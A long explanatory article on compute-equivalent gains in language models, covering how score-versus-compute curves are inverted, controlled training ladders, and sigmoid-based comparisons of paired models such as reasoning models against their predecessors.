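# Estimating compute-equivalent gains separately for each language model benchmark

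## What a compute-equivalent gain on one benchmark means

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures an improvement in artificial intelligence by the amount of computation it replaces. Researchers take a newer model's score on a benchmark and estimate how much more training computation an older method would have needed to match it. If the older method would have needed five times as much, the gain is 5. The same change to a language model can produce a gain of more than 1,000 on one benchmark and about 5 on another, so a gain reported without its benchmark leaves out important information.

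### Scores and training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Developers often keep this number private, so outsiders approximate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right.

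Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points, at least over the middle of the range. The research organisation Epoch AI plotted this relation for GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH Level 5 (the hardest tier of a set of competition problems). On GPQA Diamond, most models below $10^{24}$ FLOP do no better than guessing, and above that point scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the same increase adds about 17 points, with much more scatter around the trend.

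Benchmark scores stop at 0 and 100, so a straight line cannot describe the whole range. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an S-shaped curve that levels off. The paper draws on results for about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. It fits the curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute, to show what a developer could attain with a given compute budget. Curves fitted to earlier generations described later releases well on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematical reasoning, though, the attainable score at a given budget kept rising from one generation to the next. Something other than compute was improving, and a CEG can express that improvement in units of compute.

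### From a score to an amount of compute

The calculation starts from a baseline curve, $s = f(C)$, which gives the score $s$ that the older method reaches with training compute $C$. Suppose a new model used compute $C_{\text{new}}$ and scored $s_{\text{new}}$. Reading the baseline curve backwards gives $C^*$, the compute at which the older method would reach that same score:

$$C^* = f^{-1}(s_{\text{new}}), \qquad \text{CEG} = \frac{C^*}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

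Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, $\log_{10} \text{CEG} = \log_{10} C^* - \log_{10} C_{\text{new}}$. On a chart of score against log-compute, this difference is the horizontal distance from the new model to the baseline curve at the new model's score. An improved method shifts the curve to the left by this distance.

The name comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as prompting methods and fine-tuning. Their recipe has four steps:

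1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$ without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute and the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that would bring the plain model up to the second score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Both models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no other balance of parameters and data would reach the same score with less compute. Published model families are often not compute-optimal, and the ratio then partly reflects the baseline's poor balance of parameters and data.

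The same arithmetic works for a change that makes training worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) applies it to the damage from repeated training text, using loss in place of a benchmark score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The baseline is a law fitted to runs without repetition. Inverting it gives the compute needed to reach the measured loss $L$ without repetition, $C^*(L) = (K/(L-E))^{1/\gamma}$, where $E$ is the floor that loss approaches with unlimited compute, and $K$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Dividing $C^*$ by the compute used gave about 0.67 for a model with 344 million parameters. Repetition had in effect wasted about a third of the model's training compute, although the gap in loss looked small.

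The calculation sometimes has no sensible answer. If the baseline levels off below the new model's score, no amount of compute brings the older method up to that score, and $C^*$ does not exist. If extra compute barely helps on a benchmark, almost any improvement produces an enormous CEG. Davidson and colleagues had a different problem when they estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. On a set of algebra problems called Aqua, the larger of their two baseline models scored below the smaller one. The fitted line therefore had scores falling as compute rose, and it gave a CEG of 0.05, which they dismissed as meaningless.

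### Why percentage points do not carry over

The obvious alternative is a vertical comparison, in which one holds compute fixed and reports how many points the new model gains. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the same choice for the money spent on running a model: one can compare scores at a fixed expenditure, or compare how much it costs to reach a given score. Vertical comparisons are easier to make because they need only two scores and no curve, but equal point gains can represent different amounts of progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) observed that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. There is even less reason to expect a point on one benchmark to be worth the same as a point on another.

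Slopes supply an exchange rate. If the baseline gains $b$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, a model that leads by $\Delta$ points at equal compute has

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta / b}$$

With Epoch AI's slopes, a 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond corresponds to $10^{20/12}$, or about 46, times as much compute. The same lead on MATH Level 5 corresponds to $10^{20/17}$, or about 15, times as much.

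| Lead at equal compute | CEG on GPQA Diamond (12 points per tenfold) | CEG on MATH Level 5 (17 points per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 points | 46 | 15 |
| 30 points | 316 | 58 |

The compute-equivalent gain depends exponentially on the number of points, so the two columns differ more as the lead grows. A modest error in the slope has a similar effect.

These slopes are only illustrative. Epoch AI pooled models of different dates and makers, and its charts show recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outscoring older ones at equal compute. If newer models in such a pool also tend to be larger, the fitted line includes some of the progress that a CEG should measure and is steeper than a true baseline curve. The two larger Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released together, provide some evidence of this. From the 70-billion-parameter version to the 405-billion one,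 compute rises almost fivefold and the score rises by six points on each benchmark, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, a 20-point lead would be equivalent to nearly 200 times the compute on either test. Two models with errors of a few points each are not enough to establish a slope, but they show that the estimated gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Davidson and colleagues found a much wider spread in a real case, Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Using straight-line fits, they estimated the gain from that training at 1,700 on the MATH benchmark, 67 on a set of university course problems, and 5 on both GSM8k (school word problems) and the science part of the general-knowledge test MMLU. They thought some of these values were implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fits.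 A direct comparison of model sizes narrowed the spread but still put the gain below 9 on GSM8k and MMLU and above 67 on the harder mathematics.

### The 44-fold fall in vision, and language-modelling loss

Before the term "compute-equivalent gain" existed, Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the same idea to AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained later designs until each matched AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and compared how much compute each one needed. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved every 16 months. OpenAI likened the effect to an adjustment for inflation, since a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

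That experiment also showed that a small change in target accuracy can greatly change a horizontal reading. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its makers had stopped at pass 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a factor of 30 instead of 44. Progress also varied by task. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

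For language models the usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They trained no series of old and new models. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three bodies of text, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, and fitted an equation for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

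$N_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ are a model's parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. A newer model therefore counts as if it were larger and had seen more text. Because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. The estimated compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this is a reduction by a factor of about 22,000, although no reduction even half that size appears directly in the data.

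Ho and colleagues let the constants $A$ and $B$ differ among the three benchmarks but assumed the same rate of progress for all of them. Allowing separate rates predicted held-out models very slightly better, but they kept the common rate because it did essentially as well with fewer parameters and gave one number that was easier to interpret. The 8.4-month figure therefore depends on assuming a single rate for all three benchmarks, and it measures progress in predicting text rather than answering questions.

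### Three quantities that share the name

Writers use "compute-equivalent gain" and "efficiency gain" loosely, for at least three things.

The first kind of compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the gain from one technique, with everything else held as constant as possible. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer had a CEG of 7.2 relative to the other architectures in their data, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This kind of CEG measures a one-time improvement rather than a rate of progress over time.

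A CEG can also measure how efficient a whole model is relative to a baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls GPT-5 more efficient than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute and it still scores higher on GPQA Diamond, among other tests. The difference between two such models combines the effects of architecture, data, fine-tuning and whatever else changed, and the ratio doesn't show how much each contributed. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by its CEG gives its "effective compute", the amount the older method would have needed to match its score.

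The annual efficiency factor is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed score falls in one year. A gain of $G$ between models released $t$ years apart corresponds to an annual factor of $g = G^{1/t}$. A 2026 essay from Epoch AI uses this conversion to estimate an annual factor of 2 to 5 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025 that does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, with about the same training compute. Over five years, those two factors compound to CEGs of 32 and about 3,100, so a small difference in the annual factor becomes a very large difference in the CEG. An annual factor calculated from one pair of models applies only to that pair, and replacing either model could change it.

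Some authors report the annual factor as a halving time, the number of months $T$ in which the required compute falls by half:

$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g}, \qquad g = 2^{12/T}$$

A halving time of 16 months, as in the AlexNet study, equals a factor of 1.7 a year. Ho and colleagues' 8.4 months equals a factor of 2.7 a year, and a factor of 10 a year equals a halving time of 3.6 months. A few authors prefer the natural logarithm of the annual factor, which lets them add rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, lists the 8.4-month estimate as 0.99 per year.

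### The assumption of parallel curves

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute newer designs needed to reach the old score. A CEG as defined above measures how much more compute the old method would need to reach the new score. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions legitimate, but warn that they agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

One number describes the improvement only if the old and new curves on the chart are the same horizontal distance apart at every score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. The usual single figure is the value of $f$ at one chosen compute budget. If $f$ is constant, it can be measured at any score that both methods can reach. Otherwise, a reported CEG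 needs to include the score or compute budget at which it was measured. For some changes, including the move to the transformer, the gain grows with compute.

Many estimates use equations that assume the gain is the same at every score. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a method for cheaper training, relates compute to an average benchmark score $S$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) by $C = K(1-S)^{-1/\alpha}$, so each further point takes more compute as the score approaches 1. The constant $K$ depends on the training recipe, while $\alpha$ comes from a single fit to a set of existing models. Dividing one recipe's compute by another's at the same score leaves only the ratio of their $K$ values. The equation therefore makes the ratio the same at 30% and at 90%, regardless of how the models actually performed. Testing whether a gain is constant requires training models with both the old and new methods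 at several compute budgets and comparing the curves.

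## Controlled training runs at several compute budgets

The most direct way to estimate a compute-equivalent gain is to train models with the old and new methods on the same text at a series of compute budgets, called a ladder. Plotting performance against compute gives a curve for each method. The curves differ only because the methods differ, and the horizontal distance between them is the gain. Most published ladders use small models and compare loss. A few also include benchmark scores, on which the gain can be several times smaller or somewhat larger than the gain in loss.

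### From a ladder to a gain

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, spell out the whole procedure. They compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Their baseline is AdamW, the usual choice, and their new method, ADANA, draws on a longer stretch of past updates as training goes on. The ladder runs from 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters with 20 training tokens per parameter, or from about $4 \times 10^{16}$ to $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. They proceed as follows:

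1. Fix the model size and number of tokens at each rung, so that both methods use the same compute.
2. Tune the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each method. They search directly at the smaller sizes and use a fitted rule for the largest.
3. Train both methods at every rung and record the final losses.
4. Join the baseline's losses with straight lines.
5. Take the new method's loss at a rung, find the compute at which the baseline's line reaches it, and divide by the compute of that rung.

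At the largest compute budget, a better method reaches a loss that the baseline never reached, so the baseline's line has no matching point for step 5. Ferbach and colleagues extend that line past the largest budget, keeping the slope of its final segment. They find that AdamW, the baseline, would need up to 40% more compute to match ADANA, a CEG of up to 1.4. The gain grew with scale at one setting of ADANA's main parameter and shrank at another.

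The top rung is usually the one people care about, and it is always the one that needs this extension. The choice of axis matters a good deal because the procedure draws straight lines against compute, not log-compute, while real loss curves bend. Suppose that the baseline's loss above its floor falls as $C^{-0.1}$ and that the true gain is 1.4 everywhere. If the rungs differ in compute by a factor of 3.6, as the two largest models that Ferbach and colleagues list do, the procedure returns a gain of 1.7 at the lower rung and 1.2 at the upper one. These errors arise because the straight line runs above the true curve between rungs and below it past the last rung. Drawing the lines against log-compute brings both estimates within 3% of 1.4.

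Many researchers instead fit a smooth curve to the results from all the compute budgets, which averages out some noise but adds assumptions. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017. They got a gain of 1.33 from fitted curves and 2.7 from individual training runs.

A design that needs less compute trains each method once and estimates the gain from the losses recorded during training. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps per run. They counted the steps each variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss and divided 50,000 by that number. If a variant never reached that loss, they took the variant's best loss as the target and counted the steps the baseline needed to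 reach it. This method is less reliable when the learning rate falls on a schedule, because a model halfway through a long run has not had the final drop in loss that a run planned for half the length would have had.

### Gains that change with scale

Sanderson and colleagues divided innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large models. They put layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster implementation of the transformer's attention step) in the compute-independent group. Together these gave a CEG of 3.48 in the 50-million-parameter model but only 1.80 in the larger one. This drop is hard to reconcile with the "compute-independent" label, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

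Two other entries in their results do not fit the stated rule. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention both had a lower final loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1. The reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. These two values are weak evidence that the techniques catch up to the baseline as models get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from an older and larger change, from the LSTM to the transformer, at several compute budgets. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads text one token at a time and was the standard design for language before 2017. They trained LSTMs and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each design, and subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 at a remaining loss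 of 2.5.

The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. Write the loss above the floor as $A_T C^{-\alpha_T}$ for the transformer and $A_L C^{-\alpha_L}$ for the LSTM. Setting the two equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

$$\text{CEG}(C) = \left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_L} C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1}$$

where $C$ is the transformer's compute. With equal slopes the last exponent is zero and the gain is constant. The published slopes are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gain rises as $C^{0.39}$, or by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

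At $10^{23}$ FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 7,900. This extrapolates the curve by a factor of 500,000 in compute, because the largest transformer in the experiment used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, by the usual approximation. Even the figure of 29 requires some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM used only about $10^{17}$ FLOP and would have needed about eight times more to reach the corresponding loss.

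The table shows how a 25% error in the difference between the slopes would change the extrapolation. The LSTM's loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP stays at its fitted value, and only the rate at which that loss falls varies.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Difference in slopes 25% smaller | Published slopes | Difference in slopes 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 22 | 37 | 70 |
| $10^{19}$ | 75 | 220 | 840 |
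| $10^{21}$ | 250 | 1,300 | 9,900 |
| $10^{23}$ | 860 | 7,900 | 118,000 |

An error that large is quite possible. The statistical margin on each slope is only about 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the assumed floor and the choice of data to matter more than that margin. They found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings could make the LSTM's curve steeper. Their sensitivity test covers all the innovations they studied, at the budget of a typical notable model in 2023 ($1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP). Their central estimate at that budget is 3,360, and the same 25% error moves it to anywhere between 485 and 35,860.

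Sanderson and colleagues took a comparison on English-to-French translation from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and it allows a rough outside check at an intermediate scale. The large transformer used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and did about as well as an ensemble of convolutional networks that used $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, a gain of 52. At the same compute, Gundlach and colleagues' fit for an early transformer gives about 175. This mismatch does not refute the fit, because the task is different and the convolutional networks were probably stronger baselines than a single-layer LSTM. But it suggests that an extrapolated gain of several thousand over an LSTM is a poor guide to the gain over the best alternative of the time.

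A gain can also depend on scale because of how developers divide their compute. Kaplan scaling, an influential recipe from 2020, puts most additional compute into larger models, while Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, splits it about equally between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling, assuming developers had followed Kaplan scaling exactly. The formula gives almost no gain at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a gain of 1.8 at $10^{21}$ and 7.3 at $10^{23}$.

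When gains depend on scale, the annual efficiency factor also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token, trained with increasingly large compute budgets. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so that comparison shows no annual improvement. The recipe never changes, so the apparent progress over the LSTM comes entirely from larger budgets.

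A ladder can measure the combined gain from several changes, which can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× for the full change from the LSTM to a modern transformer, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains of each step gave 21.7×. Sanderson and colleagues found less overlap among their three techniques, which gave 3.48× together, against a product of 3.65×.

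### Measuring the shift on each benchmark

All of these gains are in loss on general text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure gains separately for different kinds of data. For each dataset, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss over its training steps. They find the step at which the curve reaches the new model's loss and divide it by the step at which the curve reaches the baseline's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the new model does only as well on that dataset as the baseline did halfway through training. In their smaller experiments, they repeat the training three times and give 90% confidence intervals for the average ratio. The same method would work for a benchmark score that rises steadily during training.

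*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of benchmark scores on a ladder. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, predicts text one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and can fill in several gaps at a time, which makes it faster to run but more compute-intensive to train. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models in ten variants at five main budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP. At each budget they tried at least seven model sizes and fitted a curve to find the lowest loss achievable with that much compute.

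At $10^{20}$ FLOP, the basic diffusion model needed 12.8 times as much compute as the autoregressive model to reach the same loss, a CEG of about 0.08. An older scoring rule, which gives only an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss, gave a multiple of 17.8 for the same trained models. Extending the diffusion model's curve down to the autoregressive model's loss instead gave 10.5. Wang and colleagues prefer 12.8 because it requires no extrapolation.

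Another test compared the fitted curves with training runs at a budget three times larger than any used for the fit. The autoregressive model and two improved diffusion models all finished with a loss about 1.1% higher than predicted, but the gaps between them were within 2% of the prediction. At least over this short extrapolation, the curves predicted the differences between methods much better than the loss of any one method.

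Wang and colleagues began with eleven benchmarks and dropped three. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, accuracy was 50.8% at the largest budget, against 50% for guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell as compute rose. Accuracy on COPA, which tests cause and effect, improved with compute, but the test has only 100 questions, so each score had a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 2 points or less on the others. Scores on the remaining eight rose with compute when averaged over all the variants.

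That screen is adequate for comparing average scores, but estimating a compute-equivalent gain requires a baseline whose score rises with each increase in compute. The autoregressive model's score drops at least once as compute increases on four of the eight tests. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, it gains only 1.3 points over a 17-fold increase in compute, and the basic diffusion model scores lower at its largest compute budget than the autoregressive model does at its smallest. The baseline rises more steadily on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), ARC-easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

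The table gives the compute multiple for each measure, which is the compute the diffusion model used divided by the compute the autoregressive model would need for the same score. The loss multiples are those Wang and colleagues report. The others are calculated from their accuracy scores, using linear interpolation in log compute between training budgets.

| Diffusion model at $10^{20}$ FLOP | Loss | HellaSwag | ARC-easy | LAMBADA | Average score on eight tests |
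|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (whole sequence at once) | 12.8 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Every multiple on these benchmarks is smaller than the corresponding multiple in loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that improvements in loss carry over to accuracy. The average scores do rank the models in broadly the same order as loss does, but the basic model's handicap is a factor of less than 3 when measured by average score, compared with 13 when measured by loss.

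The individual entries are uncertain. On ARC-easy, an error of one point changes the multiple by a factor of about 1.5, which may be why that column does not fall steadily. Wang and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and the basic model's LAMBADA score fell by 3.2 points between the first and second rungs. But noise of this size cannot explain all of the difference between the benchmark results and the loss result. The basic model scored 29.6% on LAMBADA and 33.4% on HellaSwag, while a multiple of 12.8 would have required scores of about 18% and 30%.

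For the basic model, the multiple on HellaSwag rises from 2.8 at $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to 4.1 at $10^{20}$, while the multiple in loss stays between 12 and 13. One possible reason for the difference is that loss depends on the probability of every token in a text, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank the right answer first. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

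In another recent comparison, the gain was larger on the benchmark than in loss. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some of the transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones. It matched the MMLU accuracy of Olmo 3, the institute's ordinary transformer, with 49% fewer training tokens. The blog post *What Scaling Laws For Hybrid LLMs Can Tell Us About Pretraining Mixtures* reports a saving of 35% for equal loss on web text. If both designs use about the same compute per token, these savings are CEGs of 2.0 on MMLU and 1.5 in loss. The comparison covers one model size, so it doesn't test whether the difference persists at other scales.

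### Limits of the design

Cost keeps these ladders far below the scale of leading models. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, and the largest budget in their main ladder was $10^{20}$ FLOP. Ferbach and colleagues' largest run used about 50,000 times less compute than the training of Llama 3.1-405B. Gains on harder benchmarks can't be measured at this scale. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, most models this small score no better than chance, so the old and new curves would both be flat.

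Uneven tuning can also bias a controlled comparison. Researchers usually know their new method better than the old one, so they may tune the baseline less well. A poorly tuned baseline, as the LSTM may have been, inflates the estimated gain.

Holding the data fixed isolates the method but leaves out gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that these gains may make up most of the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) crossed model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with text collections from 2019 to 2025. On a simple reading, their result shows that better data accounted for most progress between 2019 and 2024 and model design for much less, but they caution against this reading. Loss is a poor measure in such an experiment because it depends on the text used to calculate it, so benchmark scores become more important.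 Outsiders can run the experiment only with public collections, since they cannot retrain an old method on the private data behind a leading model.

These experiments also stop at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune their models to follow instructions and, in many cases, train them to reason at length. The experiments therefore cannot measure how much of a gain remains after that later training, or how much the later training adds.

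## Paired models read off a sigmoid curve

Released models include the later training that ladders leave out. Outsiders can estimate how much a new technique in that training adds by comparing two released models, one with the technique and one without. They fit a sigmoid curve relating benchmark score to training compute across a model family, then use it to convert the pair's difference in score into an equivalent amount of training compute. This method requires no training runs, but it does require published scores, estimates of training compute and two models that differ in little besides the technique.

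### Solving the curve for compute

The curve is usually a sigmoid, which relates the score $s$ to training compute $C$ through four parameters:

$$s = l + \frac{u-l}{1+\exp\left(-k(\ln C - m)\right)}$$

The lower limit $l$ is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on questions with four options. The upper limit $u$ is the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. It equals 1, or slightly less if the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes. The midpoint $m$ is the value of $\ln C$ at which the score lies halfway between the limits, and $k$ sets how steeply the score rises. Solving for compute gives

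$$\ln C^* = m + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{s-l}{u-s}$$

Researchers insert the score of the model with the technique, then divide $C^*$ by the training compute of its counterpart to get the CEG.

Suppose the counterpart lies exactly on the curve with a score of 0.50, and the technique raises the score to 0.75. With $l = 0.25$ and $u = 1$, the fraction inside the logarithm rises from 0.5 to 2, and the CEG is $4^{1/k}$. That equals 32 if $k$ is 0.4 and about 10 if $k$ is 0.6, so an error in the steepness matters a great deal. The midpoint cancels out, so an error that doubled every compute estimate in the family would not change the CEG.

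Real models seldom lie exactly on the curve. Write $s_0$ and $C_0$ for the counterpart's score and compute, and $s_1$ for the score with the technique. The logarithm of the gain then has two parts:

$$\ln \text{CEG} = \underbrace{\ln C^*(s_1) - \ln C^*(s_0)}_{\text{technique}} + \underbrace{\ln C^*(s_0) - \ln C_0}_{\text{counterpart's lead}}$$

If the counterpart already scored like a model with twice its compute, an estimated CEG of 9 includes that factor of 2, so the technique accounts for only a factor of 4.5.

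Readings near either end of the curve are the least reliable. A small error $\delta s$ in the score changes the estimate by about

$$\delta \ln C^* = \frac{(u-l)\,\delta s}{k(s-l)(u-s)}$$

With $l = 0.25$ and $u = 1$, the same error in the score produces an error in log compute four times as large at a score of 0.95 as at 0.60. If $k = 0.4$, a two-point error changes the estimated compute by a factor of 1.3 at 0.60 and about 2.9 at 0.95.

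### Techniques valued one benchmark at a time

This kind of estimate goes back to a 2023 survey of post-training techniques by Davidson and colleagues. They used results from the papers that introduced each technique, rather than running their own experiments, and estimated the technique's compute-equivalent gain separately on each benchmark.

Where a paper gave scores for at least three sizes of the plain model, the researchers could fit score against the logarithm of training compute and invert the fit, though they used a straight line rather than a sigmoid. Otherwise, they looked for a small model with the technique that outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3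 on factual questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

The table shows how widely some estimates for a single technique vary. Its last column gives the effect on inference compute, the computation a trained model uses each time it answers.

| Technique | Among the larger gains | Among the smaller gains | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | None on translation | Unchanged |
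| Retrieving similar text from a database | 43 on WikiText-103 | Almost none on LAMBADA | Up to 1.1 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | About 2 on two question-answering tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 67 on a letter-joining puzzle | 1.2 on MMLU | Up to 10 times |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and preferences) | More than 3,900 in human ratings | None on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

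Some of this spread is easy to explain. For example, a calculator doesn't help with translation. Davidson and colleagues also point out that InstructGPT's developers trained it to produce answers that human raters prefer, so ratings from such people make it look better.

The two chain-of-thought figures come from different model families and different benchmarks. The higher one uses Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. PaLM's scores therefore rose less with compute than they should have, which inflates the estimated gain. Davidson and colleagues give this as one reason the other family's figures are lower, another being that its benchmarks are less mathematical.

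Two kinds of selection also raise the published values. When several pairs of models gave results on the same benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest. Researchers who introduce a technique also tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well. The survey is good evidence that gains differ greatly among benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the typical gain.

### Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models

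In August 2025 Epoch AI applied the sigmoid method to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, about a year earlier, and it far outscored its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, in science and mathematics.

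Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT series on each of three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition. It paired o1-preview, o1-medium, o1-high and o3-high with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. "Medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the user requests. Epoch AI had no Mock AIME score for o1-high. It estimated that the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so nearly all of the gain had to come from something other than extra training. On GPQA Diamond, the compute-equivalent gain of o1-high over GPT-4o was about 9.

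The other pairs were Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it considered with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which 3.7 reasons at length before answering. Anthropic had called 3.7 without extended thinking an upgraded version of 3.5, and Epoch AI assumed the upgrade consisted of reasoning training. Across both families, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

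Other model families were unsuitable. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points to fit a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Gemini.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the compute-equivalent gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. Both estimates used the same pair of models and the same method, so the difference came from the benchmarks or from errors in their fitted curves.

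Such differences are hard to attribute to the benchmarks alone, because the two model families don't show the same order on the two mathematics benchmarks. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models did the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on different kinds of problems, or the errors may be large enough to reverse the order. Epoch AI noted the reversal without explaining it, and two families are too few to determine the cause.

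Epoch AI also looked for benchmarks on which reasoning made no difference. For every benchmark in its collection with suitable pairs, it compared the average score of the reasoning models with that of their non-reasoning counterparts. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, which implies a CEG of about 1, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped little on GeoBench, in which models identify where a photograph was taken, and on a creative-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur.

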